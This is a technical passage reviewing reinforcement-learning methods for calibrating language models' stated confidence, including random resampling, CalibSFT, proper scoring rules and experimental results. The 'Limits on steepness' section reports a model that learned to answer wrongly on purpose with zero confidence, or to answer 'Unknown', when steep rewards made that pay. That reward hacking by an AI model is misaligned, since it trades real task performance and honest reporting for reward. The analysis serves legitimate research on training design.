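The update has to include the random draws that earn less than the model's own number, even though they push the model back toward 9, because without them the reward would no longer favour honest values. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct and the model states 9. When the answer is wrong, a random 0 beats the 9 by 0.81, and a random 6 beats it by only 0.45. When the answer is right, both draws earn less than the 9, so discarding the losing draws would leave only the cases in which the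 answer is wrong, and 0 would look better than the honest 6.

### Clipping

With the common clipping constant of 0.2, the training objective rewards raising a confidence value's probability from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1.2 in 10,000 after one successful batch. At that rate, the probability would take 47 successful batches in a row to reach one half.

That is a short time for these runs, provided the value appears in every batch. If no confidences were replaced, it would appear in only about one in twenty batches of 512 rollouts. With ε at 0.2, it would appear about nine times per batch. Replacement therefore removes the wait between steps, but clipping still limits their size.

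Clipping might have no effect. In the worked example, the probability of stating 3 at first rises by only about 4 percent per step, below the limit of 20 percent. A program that makes a single update from each batch never reaches the limit either, because the ratio is 1 when it computes that update. The limit matters when the program uses a high learning rate or reuses each batch several times.

Evidence on this point comes from *SCARL* (2026), a paper on varied reasoning whose method adjusts advantages to keep a model's outputs diverse. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the method raised the entropy of the model's choices late in training to 2.0 times the usual level with one training algorithm, 4.1 times with a second and 11 times with a third. With a fourth, GRPO, it slowed the loss of diversity but did not prevent a collapse. The paper attributes this to GRPO's symmetric clipping, which, following Yu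 and colleagues (2025), it describes as especially restrictive for improbable tokens. The explanation is plausible, but the four algorithms differ in more than their clipping, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping.

Clipping did no lasting harm in Bereket and Leskovec's small model, even with ten updates from each batch. But their result concerns where training ends up, and the main problem with a rare confidence value is how long training takes to get there.

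The implementer also has to choose which probability to use as the denominator of PPO's ratio. If it is the probability the model gave the replacement number before the update, the ratio starts at 1 and the update is unweighted. If it is the probability with which the number was drawn, the ratio also serves as an importance weight, and clipping interferes with that weight in two ways.

- For the rare 3, the ratio starts at 0.0055, far below the lower limit of 0.8. PPO ignores a sample below that limit when its advantage is negative but keeps it when its advantage is positive. The 3 is therefore rewarded when it does well and never penalized when it does badly, which is the distortion described above.
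- For the common 9, the ratio starts at 0.999/0.817, or 1.22, just above the upper limit of 1.2. PPO now ignores the 9 when it does well and penalizes it when it does badly.

The first distortion lasts much longer than the second, which disappears once ε falls below about 0.18. To get exact importance weights, a program should apply them outside the clipped ratio.

### Which values to draw

Drawing evenly from the whole scale is the simplest choice, but it is heavily penalized under the logarithmic rule. The worst of the eleven values, which is 0 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong, earns −6.91, compared with −2.30 for the next worst. It accounts for almost half of the average penalty on a random draw. This is why leaving out 0 and 10 reverses the result in the last row of the table above. The Brier rule penalizes such draws less severely because its lowest reward is −1.

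In GRPO, one such draw can distort the comparison between the other responses in its group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, seven with a confidence of 9 and one with a 7. The 7 is the worst of the eight and gets an advantage of −2.65. If the program replaces one of the 9s with a 0, the group's average reward falls so far that the 7 gets an advantage of +0.28, and the update encourages the 7 when it should discourage it. PPO's value model avoids this particular problem.

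The program can also restrict which numbers it draws. The bandit algorithm in *Conformal bandits* (2025) limits random exploration to options other than the one that currently looks best. Applied to stated confidence, this would mean never redrawing the number the model has just written, which raises the share of each alternative from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. Drawing only numbers below the model's own would concentrate the samples on the lower confidences that an overconfident model needs to try. But if the model became too cautious, these draws would not help it return to higher numbers.

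A third option is to draw only the values next to the model's own, such as 8 or 10 after a 9. This avoids most of the trap described above. Under the Brier rule with ε at 0.2, a model that states one value almost every time can get stuck only if that value is within about 0.12 of the honest one. With draws over the full scale, it can get stuck at 6 when the honest value is 3. However, drawing only neighbouring values is slower. If 8 starts at a probability of one in 10,000, the model takes several hundred steps to move from 9 to 8, and must then move down five more values. The method makes most sense for models that already state 7 and 8 fairly often, but those models also need the least help.

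On a scale from 0 to 100, an ε of 0.2 assigns each value to only about 0.2 percent of rollouts, or roughly one per batch of 512. A program can draw from eleven round numbers instead of all 101 so that each value appears more often.

### How fast to lower ε

Lowering ε limits the damage from the missing importance weights. When ε reaches zero, the samples again come from the model's own probabilities, and the update becomes the ordinary policy gradient. The random phase then mainly gives the ordinary phase a broader starting distribution, much as supervised fine-tuning on varied confidences can.

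The two usual schedules are linear, with ε_t = ε_0(1 − t/T), and exponential, with ε_t = ε_0 exp(−γt). Here ε_0 is the starting rate, t the current step, T the total number of steps and γ the speed of decay. *Conformal bandits* uses an exponential schedule and argues that decay suits stationary problems, in which the rewards of the options don't change over time. In these problems, exploration is most useful early, and continuing it after the learner has found the best option only reduces reward.

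Rewarding Doubt comes close to being stationary, because it does not train the answers and their accuracy stayed the same. Training with a combined reward for correctness and calibration is not close to stationary, because accuracy can change. If a model's accuracy on some kind of question rises from 40 to 70 percent, the honest confidence rises too, and a training run that stopped exploring while accuracy was 40 percent may have stopped too soon. A small permanent ε would be safer in this case but would add a small permanent bias.

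*CDE* (2025) comes closest to testing schedules in language models. It adds an exploration bonus to the reward and compares four ways of handling the bonus over time. A staircase schedule, which keeps the bonus strong early and then removes it abruptly, worked best. Linear and cosine schedules gave smaller gains, which the paper attributes to weakening the bonus too early. This ranking may not carry over to random resampling, which changes the samples rather than the reward, but the paper's explanation would still apply.

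The table compares three schedules for a run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts per step.

| Schedule | ε at step 200 | ε at step 400 | ε at step 800 | Random draws of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, from 0.2 to 0 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | about 4,700 |
| Exponential, from 0.2 to 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | about 3,000 |
| Staircase, 0.2 for 500 steps and then 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | about 4,700 |

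The linear and staircase schedules produce the same number of random draws, but the staircase produces them earlier, when the model's own samples vary least.

Replacing values for a short time still saves most of the steps. In the worked example, the model needed 150 steps to move away from 9 with continuous replacement and 3,700 without any. If the program stops replacing values after 50 steps, the model needs roughly 500 more. At the point where replacement stops, the model states values other than 9 about 0.75 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, and the ordinary gradient is proportionally larger.

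Stopping the replacements too late causes a less obvious problem. Once the model's usual value beats a random draw, every further replacement makes that value look better by comparison, so the model becomes more certain of it whether or not it is right. If the model has settled on 6 when the honest value is 3, continued replacement makes 3 rarer, and the final phase with ε at zero again has too little exploration. It would be sensible to lower ε once the model's own values, before any replacement, vary enough across repeated answers to the same question, and not only from one question to another.

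### Effects on the rest of the response

Random resampling works most cleanly when the model writes its confidence last and the update affects only the confidence, as in Rewarding Doubt. Many other set-ups don't meet both conditions.

Some methods train the answer and the confidence together. In the GRPO objective that Wang and colleagues use, every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the reasoning tokens. Suppose eight responses are all correct, seven state a confidence of 0.9, and the program has replaced the eighth's confidence with 0. Under the combined reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and c is the confidence, the seven earn 0.99 and the eighth earns 0, so its advantage before scaling is −0.87. The update then discourages the eighth response's correct reasoning because of a confidence that the program inserted.

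Low random values also weaken the incentive to be right. Under this reward, a correct answer at confidence c earns 2c more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 when the model states 0.9, but it averages only 1.0 over evenly drawn random values and is zero when c is 0. The program can avoid both effects by letting the random number affect only the training of the confidence tokens and by training the reasoning on correctness alone. Bani-Harouni and colleagues restrict all of ConRad's training to the confidence tokens.

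A random number can also contradict what the model wrote just before it. If the model reasons that its answer is certain and the program then inserts a 2, training rewards or punishes a 2 that follows an argument for a 10. At worst, the model learns to ignore its reasoning when it picks a number. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* deals with a similar mismatch in its bandit experiments by supplying a template rationale for exploratory actions, so the model can train on a response whose reasoning matches its action.

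A different problem is that the model writes any text after the number in response to the random value. In LA-CDM, the decision agent reads the stated confidence and is prompted to keep requesting tests until it is sufficiently confident. If the program changed a 9 to a 2, the agent might order an unnecessary CT scan, which LA-CDM prices at $1,306, and that cost would reduce the agent's reward. The stated confidence does seem to influence the decision agent. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe a case in which the system gave a wrong diagnosis too early, probably because the confidence stated with the hypothesis was too high.

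To fix this, the program can score a random value while still passing the model's own number to the decision agent. This works because the reward for a given confidence depends only on the hypothesis and the patient's actual disease.

The sentence version of ConRad is harder to protect from the side effects of random replacement, because the model states a confidence after every sentence and then continues the report. With ε at 0.2, a six-sentence report would keep all its original confidences only about 30 percent of the time. In the other reports, the model would write and judge later sentences after reading random confidences for earlier ones. It would be cleaner to generate the whole report with the model's own confidences first. The program could then return to one sentence at a time, insert a random value there, and compute the reward and the update for that position alone.

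## Broadening the confidence distribution before reinforcement learning

Random resampling makes a model's stated confidences more varied during reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can do this beforehand, using responses whose confidences cover the whole scale. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a large test of this idea. Their method, CalibSFT, improved average calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they combined it with. It is less clear whether the improvement came from giving the models more values to explore.

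### Confidence after RLCR

Damani and colleagues gave the name RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) to training with the combined reward of correctness and Brier score. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B for 160 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems. This is the run in which eight rollouts on a question contained only about five different confidence values.

The finished model's stated confidence averaged about 0.85 on MATH-500, where it got 91 percent of answers right, and still averaged about 0.75 on MinervaMath, where it got only 52 percent right.

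Across eight mathematics tests, the model's three most common confidence values made up 68 percent of its responses on average. Its stated confidences had about the same entropy as an even spread over seven values, which Wang and colleagues call an effective support of about seven. They attribute the exploration failure to the weak training signal that rarely stated values receive, so they changed the starting confidence distribution but not the reinforcement learning.

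### Building the fine-tuning data

CalibSFT works as follows.

1. The model answers each of 36,915 training questions 50 times, which gives about 1.85 million responses.
2. A checker marks every response, and the program computes the share q of correct responses to each question.
3. The program discards unfinished and badly formatted responses. In the rest, it replaces the stated confidence with the target (q + z)/2, where z is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.
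4. It sorts the responses by target and draws 349 from each of the 100 possible values, for a total of 34,900.
5. The model trains on these for 180 steps. Half the loss comes from the reasoning and answers of correct responses, and half from the confidence tokens of all responses.

Suppose the model solves a question in 15 of 50 tries, so its success rate q is 0.3. Each correct response gets a target of (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65, and each wrong one gets 0.3/2 = 0.15. The average target over all 50 responses is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3, which equals q. Wang and colleagues prove that this equality holds in expectation for any question, so these targets don't change the best single confidence for a question under a proper scoring rule. If the target were q alone, right and wrong answers to the same question would get the same target, and training would not teach the model to distinguish them.

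Step 4 broadens the distribution. Before it, 61 percent of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions either every time or never. Afterwards, those two values made up 2 percent of the data.

But equal sampling also changes the average that the proof relies on. The balanced data contain as many responses with a target of 0.65 as with 0.15, so a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to state an average confidence of 0.40 on such questions instead of 0.30. On questions it solves 90 percent of the time, the two targets are 0.95 and 0.45, so the average would be 0.70 instead of 0.90. Confidence therefore moves toward the middle of the scale unless the model can recognize its own errors.

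This drift appears on GSM8K, a set of easy word problems. After CalibSFT, the model still answered 94.6 percent of them correctly, but its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.054 of that ECE, the share of wrong answers, so underconfidence accounted for at least 0.25. RLCR then corrected the underconfidence, lowering the ECE to 0.028.

Fine-tuning on the digits also adds variety, because it teaches an uncertain model to reproduce the mixture of numbers in the data, whereas a proper scoring rule would teach it to give one intermediate number. The uncertain model in the example would still sometimes write 0.65 and sometimes 0.15. This variation is useful before reinforcement learning, though it would be poor calibration in a finished model.

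### Results with five training methods

Wang and colleagues ran each reinforcement learning method with and without CalibSFT. Besides RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, they used CoCA, DCPO and C3RL, which reward confidence in other ways. They tested the models on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering trivia, reading comprehension and reasoning puzzles. In the table, each arrow points from the result without CalibSFT to the result with it.

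| Reinforcement learning method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 → 0.142 | 0.469 → 0.255 | 0.719 → 0.799 | 0.657 → 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
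| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

Every average improved when reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning, but results on individual tests were more mixed. The ECE fell in 61 of 80 combinations of method and test, but rose from 0.077 to 0.147 for Rewarding Doubt on OlympiadBench.

CalibSFT also made the models slightly more accurate, by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. About nine-tenths of the gain outside mathematics comes from LiveBench's reasoning puzzles. The original Qwen3-8B solved 53 percent of these. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved only 26 to 33 percent without CalibSFT and 38 to 45 percent with it. So CalibSFT reduced the loss of this skill during mathematics training, but the experiments do not show why.

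The gain in discrimination lets a model answer more questions within a given error limit. Wang and colleagues allowed models to decline questions and set a confidence cut-off so that, with 95 percent statistical assurance, at most 10 percent of the answers given would be wrong. The RLCR model could then answer 31 percent of the mathematics questions without CalibSFT and 63 percent with it. On the other subjects, with a limit of 20 percent, models trained with any of the five methods could answer no questions without CalibSFT and between 17 and 23 percent with it.

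The result holds for more than one model and confidence scale. With RLCR on Gemma4-E2B, CalibSFT lowered the average ECE on six tests from 0.234 to 0.125 and raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.740. It also helped Qwen3-8B when the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 9 or as "low", "medium" or "high".

RLCR and DCPO were each run with three random seeds. In mathematics, RLCR's average AUROC was 0.821 (standard deviation 0.004) without CalibSFT and 0.863 (0.002) with it. DCPO's averages were 0.784 and 0.852, with similarly small standard deviations. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain these differences. The other three methods had one run each, but their gains in mathematics were larger than RLCR's.

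### Ablations and cost

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of CalibSFT one at a time. The table shows results on the mathematics tests after fine-tuning but before any reinforcement learning.

| Version of the fine-tuning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |
| Without equal sampling across targets | 58.0% | 0.164 | 0.817 |
| Also imitates the reasoning of wrong responses | 58.5% | 0.169 | 0.767 |
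| Same, with every token weighted equally | 58.5% | 0.277 | 0.617 |
| Correct responses only | 59.9% | 0.170 | 0.776 |
| Confidence tokens only | 43.6% | 0.174 | 0.746 |

Weighting matters most for calibration. A response can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and only a few confidence tokens, so weighting every token equally gives the confidence very little influence on training. Wang and colleagues exclude wrong reasoning so that the model does not learn to solve problems badly, but including it left accuracy unchanged and lowered the AUROC.

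Training on the confidence tokens alone lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with the original model, even though the loss excluded the reasoning. Changing how a model states its confidence can evidently disturb the weights it uses to reason. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained only the confidence and kept accuracy stable, but they used reinforcement learning and adjusted small add-on matrices.

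A separate experiment compared ways of setting the targets, using 5,400 responses to 2,700 questions and ten tries per question. In mathematics, averaging the success rate with the response's own correctness gave an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.733 for the success rate alone and 0.681 for correctness alone. Targets from token probabilities gave 0.747, those from a language model's grades gave 0.711, and those from agreement between responses gave 0.577.

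Collecting the responses takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues put the fine-tuning at 8.8 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or 6.9 percent of the 127.3 that RLCR needs for 200 steps. Generating 50 responses per question takes another 147. Together, the three stages take about 278 GPU-hours, 2.2 times as much as RLCR alone. A developer who tries several reinforcement learning methods on the same model needs to generate the responses only once, and generating ten per question would take about 32 GPU-hours.

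This means the comparison with plain RLCR somewhat favors CalibSFT. The extra 156 GPU-hours would be enough for roughly 245 more steps of RLCR, but Wang and colleagues did not give the plain version those steps. They also did not compare CalibSFT with replacing stated confidences at random or adding an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping choices varied), which are simpler ways to widen exploration. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a developer should choose CalibSFT over either one.

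### A broader start or a better one

CalibSFT widens the range of confidence values the model states and makes it better at telling right answers from wrong ones before reinforcement learning begins. Either change could explain the results in mathematics. The model trained with CalibSFT finished with a higher AUROC but gained less during RLCR, 0.064 compared with 0.105 for the model without it. It may have had less room to improve.

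The ablation without equal sampling could separate the two explanations if it were followed by reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues stopped it before that stage. The ablation had a better AUROC than full CalibSFT and a slightly better Brier score (0.166 against 0.173), but an effective support of only 3.3 values, compared with 29.9. Reinforcement learning should therefore do better from full CalibSFT if the benefit comes from breadth, and from the ablation if it comes from the head start.

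Results outside mathematics support the idea that CalibSFT helps by broadening the confidence distribution. CalibSFT alone lowered the average AUROC on these tests from 0.657 to 0.612. AUROC fell on seven of the eight tests, most sharply on trivia, where it dropped from 0.758 to 0.641 on TriviaQA and from 0.749 to 0.643 on PopQA. Yet after RLCR, the model that had gone through CalibSFT averaged 0.713, a gain of 0.101 during reinforcement learning, while the model that had not averaged 0.694, a gain of 0.037. A head start in AUROC cannot explain the CalibSFT model's higher final score, because that model began reinforcement learning with the lower AUROC.

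However, part of the larger gain is only recovery. On TriviaQA, the two models finished with nearly the same AUROC, 0.815 and 0.817. Nearly three-quarters of the final lead comes from DROP, a reading test, where the AUROC was 0.744 with CalibSFT and 0.633 without it. With DCPO, the advantage is larger and spread over more of the tests.

The initial loss outside mathematics may also be avoidable. In the smaller experiment on targets, training with the same formula gave an AUROC of 0.678 on the other subjects, above the original model's 0.657, and did about as well in mathematics as full CalibSFT. That version trained for 80 steps instead of 180, used far fewer responses, and left out questions the model always or never solved. Any of these differences could explain the better result outside mathematics. This version takes less compute to train and could serve as a starting point for reinforcement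 learning, but nobody has reported such a run.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may help for reasons other than breadth. In an earlier experiment, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 500 solutions before running RLCR on mathematics problems. Each solution was followed by DeepSeek-R1's analysis of possible mistakes, and the examples contained no confidence numbers. After RLCR, the AUROC was 0.78 with this warm-up and 0.67 without it. Practice at looking for errors may have broadened the stated numbers indirectly, but it may also have given the model better grounds for choosing them.

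As a side effect, that warm-up lowered accuracy outside mathematics from 50.9 to 43.8 percent, largely because the model put arbitrary numbers where its answer belonged. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8 percent.

### Why AUROC fell in training and rose in the tests

Wang and colleagues motivate CalibSFT partly with training curves in which RLCR fails to raise the AUROC, although RLCR did raise it in their tests. The curves probably differ from the tests because the program dropped every group of eight rollouts that were all right or all wrong. This removes many groups, since 61 percent of the fine-tuning targets were exactly 0 or 1, and all of those came from questions that the model always or never solved.

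The individual tests fit this account. AIME is a competition exam with 30 problems a year, and Wang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each. On the 2026 exam, RLCR raised the AUROC from 0.761 to 0.941, slightly above the 0.925 it reached with CalibSFT. On MinervaMath, RLCR raised the AUROC only from 0.608 to 0.616, but with CalibSFT it reached 0.730. Three of the eight mathematics tests are AIME exams, so they weigh heavily in the average.

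RLCR's failure was therefore narrower than it appears from the training curves. Its confidence did not distinguish correct from incorrect answers on MinervaMath, and it did not fall enough on harder tests. CalibSFT helped with both problems. Across the eight mathematics tests, the correlation between a test's accuracy and the model's average confidence on it rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

### Experiments in which confidence did spread

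Other groups have trained models with similar rewards and no special preparation, and reported a wide range of confidences afterwards. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found this with Rewarding Doubt, and Damani and colleagues found it with RLCR, which produced many confidences between 0.4 and 0.8 as well as lower and higher ones. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) reported a balanced distribution for DCPO, the method they introduced in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, but the confidences from their RLCR model clustered at the extremes.

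| Experiment | Starting model | Training questions | AUROC before and after | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Rewarding Doubt | Llama-3-8B | Trivia | 0.59 → 0.86 | Wide range, including low values |
| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | HotpotQA with missing evidence | 0.54 → 0.69 | Full range |
| Ma and colleagues, RLCR | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | Mathematics | 0.61 → 0.75 | Bunched at the extremes |
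| Wang and colleagues, RLCR | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.72 → 0.82 | Effective support of 6.9 values |
| Wang and colleagues, Rewarding Doubt | Qwen3-8B trained on correctness | Mathematics | 0.73 → 0.81 | Effective support of 3.5 values |

Some of the conflict comes from how the groups describe a distribution. Effective support counts values and ignores the distance between them. A model that states 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often has an effective support of only 3, even though it covers most of the scale. A model that is always confident can have an effective support of 10 if it spreads its answers evenly over the two-decimal values from 0.90 to 0.99. After CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3-8B had an effective support of 73 values outside mathematics, but much of that variety must come from differences as small as that between 0.37 and 0.38. When the model could state only multiples of 0.05, CalibSFT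 and RLCR still reached an AUROC of 0.861 in mathematics, almost the same as the 0.863 they reached when it could state any two-decimal value.

The charts also differ. Ma and colleagues plot frequencies on a logarithmic axis, which makes rare values look much more common than they are. DCPO's distribution could therefore look balanced in their chart even if one value dominated. In Wang and colleagues' version of DCPO, a single value accounted for 59 percent of the mathematics responses.

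Differences in measurement do not explain everything, though. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised the AUROC of Damani and colleagues' main model, which had only been pretrained, from 0.54 to 0.69 and lowered its ECE from 0.53 to 0.03. They also ran RLCR with the same questions on two models that had already been through post-training, and AUROC rose less. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58 and its ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.23, while OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.58. Post-training pushes stated confidence toward the top of the scale, so this pattern is consistent with a narrow starting distribution hindering learning, but the three models also differ in many other ways.

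Damani and colleagues' training questions also made low confidence easy to learn. Each question normally comes with two paragraphs of evidence, but they removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. When a model states its confidence, missing evidence is easier to detect than a subtle mistake in a long mathematical argument it has just written to support its answer.

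The two tests of Rewarding Doubt used very different settings. In the original, the model answered trivia questions without writing any reasoning and picked one of eleven numbers as its confidence. In the retest, Wang and colleagues started from a Qwen3-8B model already trained on correctness. This model wrote long solutions and apparently stated its confidence to two decimal places, judging by the number of different values it used. The retest ran for 160 steps, or about 82,000 rollouts, less than half the estimated number of confidences in the original run on QAMPARI.

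Qwen models can learn to state informative confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method raised AUROC on trivia from 0.58 to 0.89 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.60 to 0.91 for the three-billion-parameter version.

In the retest, Rewarding Doubt also improved the correctness-trained model without CalibSFT. It cut the ECE in mathematics from 0.315 to 0.169 and raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.760 to 0.830, not far below the 0.859 that Llama-3-8B reached after training on that dataset. Adding CalibSFT raised the TriviaQA AUROC by only another 0.010 and made the ECE there slightly worse. CalibSFT helped Rewarding Doubt most clearly on MinervaMath, where the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.745.

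Damani and colleagues had tried something similar and got a much worse result. They took a model already trained on correctness and used the Brier reward to train only its analysis and confidence on HotpotQA. The ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The model was right 62 percent of the time, so stating 0.62 on every question would have given it a Brier score of 0.236, about the same as its actual score of 0.24. It had apparently moved its confidence close to its average accuracy and learned almost nothing about which answers were right.

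Damani and colleagues suggest, as do Wang and colleagues, that training on correctness may have left the model with too little variety in its outputs. But the Rewarding Doubt retest also began from a correctness-trained model, and that model learned to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. One difference is that its AUROC in mathematics was already 0.73 before confidence training, whereas Damani and colleagues' model started at 0.50 on HotpotQA. Reinforcement learning can build on the confidence values a model already uses if they track correctness, but it has very little to reinforce if the model keeps stating one high number.

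## Changing the reward, the sampling or the loss

Random replacement and CalibSFT both make low confidences more common, which gives training something to reinforce. Other remedies leave the starting confidence distribution alone and change the reward, how the program samples responses, or the loss. In the earlier example, an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct, and the model states 0.9 in 99 percent of its responses and 0.3 in 1 percent. The calibrated confidence, 0.3, is missing from 92 percent of groups of eight responses, and the average push toward it under the Brier rule is only 0.0036. A remedy can supply the missing samples, enlarge the push, or do both.

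### Steeper rewards

Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c: f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one. If the honest confidence is to earn the most, the derivative of pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c) must be zero at c = p for every true probability p. This requires

f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c.

Call this shared quantity w(c). It cannot be negative, and it measures how steep the reward is at each point on the scale. A model that states c when the truth is p loses

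∫ w(t)(t − p) dt, from t = p to t = c.

For the Brier rule, w is 2 everywhere and the loss is (c − p)². For the logarithmic rule, w is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is very large near 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues constructed other proper rewards between and around these, some of which penalize high confidence lightly and others heavily. The table applies several of them to the example.

| Reward | Advantage of stating 0.3 | Share of responses that state 0.3 | Push toward 0.3 |
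|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient ("Overconfidence-1000") | 0.05 | 1% | 0.0005 |
| Lenient ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.19 | 1% | 0.0019 |
| Brier | 0.36 | 1% | 0.0036 |
| Strict ("Underconfidence-4") | 0.58 | 1% | 0.0058 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.75 | 1% | 0.0075 |
| Logarithmic | 1.02 | 1% | 0.0102 |

Switching from the Brier rule to the logarithmic one nearly triples the push toward 0.3. With exact gradients, the model would state 0.3 half the time after about 50 steps instead of 150. But 92 percent of groups would still contain no 0.3 to reward (third column). With only two values to choose between, the switch is equivalent to multiplying every reward by about 2.9. A higher learning rate would have the same effect, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel it.

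With more than two values, a steeper reward can make the problem worse. Suppose the model states 0.99 in 5 percent of its responses, 0.9 in 94 percent and 0.3 in 1 percent. Because 0.99 scores worse than 0.9, 0.9 again has a positive advantage. Under the Brier rule, the push toward 0.9 is 0.002 and the push toward 0.3 is 0.004. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes 0.99 much more heavily, they are 0.065 and 0.011. The steeper reward moves the model away from 0.99 quickly, but at first it mostly reinforces 0.9.

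Tan and colleagues tested their rewards on three small models, using mathematics problems and questions about documents. They left out the division by the standard deviation. On the BigMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after training on correctness alone and slightly less so with the most lenient proper reward. It was well calibrated with the Brier reward and the hybrid, both of which included a reward for correctness. The other models and datasets showed a similar trend, except for one combination in which many badly formatted responses lowered the accuracy.

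All the proper rewards have the same optimum, so a model that reached it would state the same confidences whichever reward it was trained on. The differences therefore show that training stopped short of the optimum. Tan and colleagues designed the lenient and strict rewards for cases where a model has limited capacity or optimization is difficult. Slow learning may also contribute, since the most lenient reward pushes toward 0.3 only about an eighth as hard as the Brier reward.

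Their main measure of these effects, accuracy minus average confidence, does not show how many confidence values a model uses. A model that states its average accuracy every time scores zero, the best possible score. The trend is evidence that the reward's shape affects average confidence, but it does not show whether a steeper reward widens the range of confidence values.

### Limits on steepness

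When training covers the answer as well as the confidence, a steeper reward can also teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right expects a reward of pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), where f and g are the rewards for correct and wrong answers. For a proper reward, the derivative of this with respect to p is f(p) − g(p), so improving an answer raises the expected reward only where a correct answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Because f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check this near zero confidence. The Brier rule with a one-point bonus for correctness just meets the condition, because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model then expects more reward from a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence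 whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

Qwen2.5-3B learned to exploit this. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which Tan and colleagues removed two sources at random.

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20% | 2% |

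On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier reward and the logarithmic reward both reduced accuracy to about zero. The hybrid reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, yet accuracy on the dataset's easier problems was 33 percent with the hybrid and 53 percent with a reward for correctness alone. A steep reward may have made training harder in some other way.

These failures are also evidence about exploration, because some responses at the end of training were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so the model had reached the bottom of the scale without any special help. The model probably gives a low number more readily after "Unknown" than after a worked-out answer. If so, it reached low confidence by first changing its answer, which does not help it express doubt about a real attempt.

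Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive similar rewards from decisions about whether to answer. They first put a risk threshold t in each prompt, chosen at random between 0 and 1. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t). A model that maximized its expected score would answer only when its chance of being right exceeded t. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct hardly adjusted its refusals to the threshold, and it refused too often even when there was no penalty for wrong answers.

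They then asked the model for a confidence instead and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds. Weighting every threshold equally gives 2cz − c², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This equals the combined reward of correctness and Brier score. Putting extra weight on very low and very high thresholds gives a logarithmic reward. Averaging removes the randomness of the threshold from the reward, but the model still has to sample a confidence to receive the reward for it.

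The ordinary reward is sometimes enough. Guo and colleagues used the same formula with GRPO on factual questions, and the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed at about 35 percent. Before training, 89 percent of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.7 and came from reasoning that a language model judged overconfident, compared with 4 percent afterwards.

Guo and colleagues explain the change with an approximation in which each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηr), where r is its reward and η a step size. Under that rule, the odds of 0.3 against 0.9 would grow by the same factor at every step, however rare 0.3 was. With η = 1, the model in the example would state 0.3 half the time after about 13 steps, or 19 if the probability of 0.3 started at one in a thousand. The ordinary gradient on separate logits takes 150 and 1,400 steps in these two cases. The approximation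 overstates how quickly rare values become more likely because it leaves out the factor of the value's own probability. Under both rules, the probability of a confidence value stays at zero if it starts there.

### Entropy bonuses

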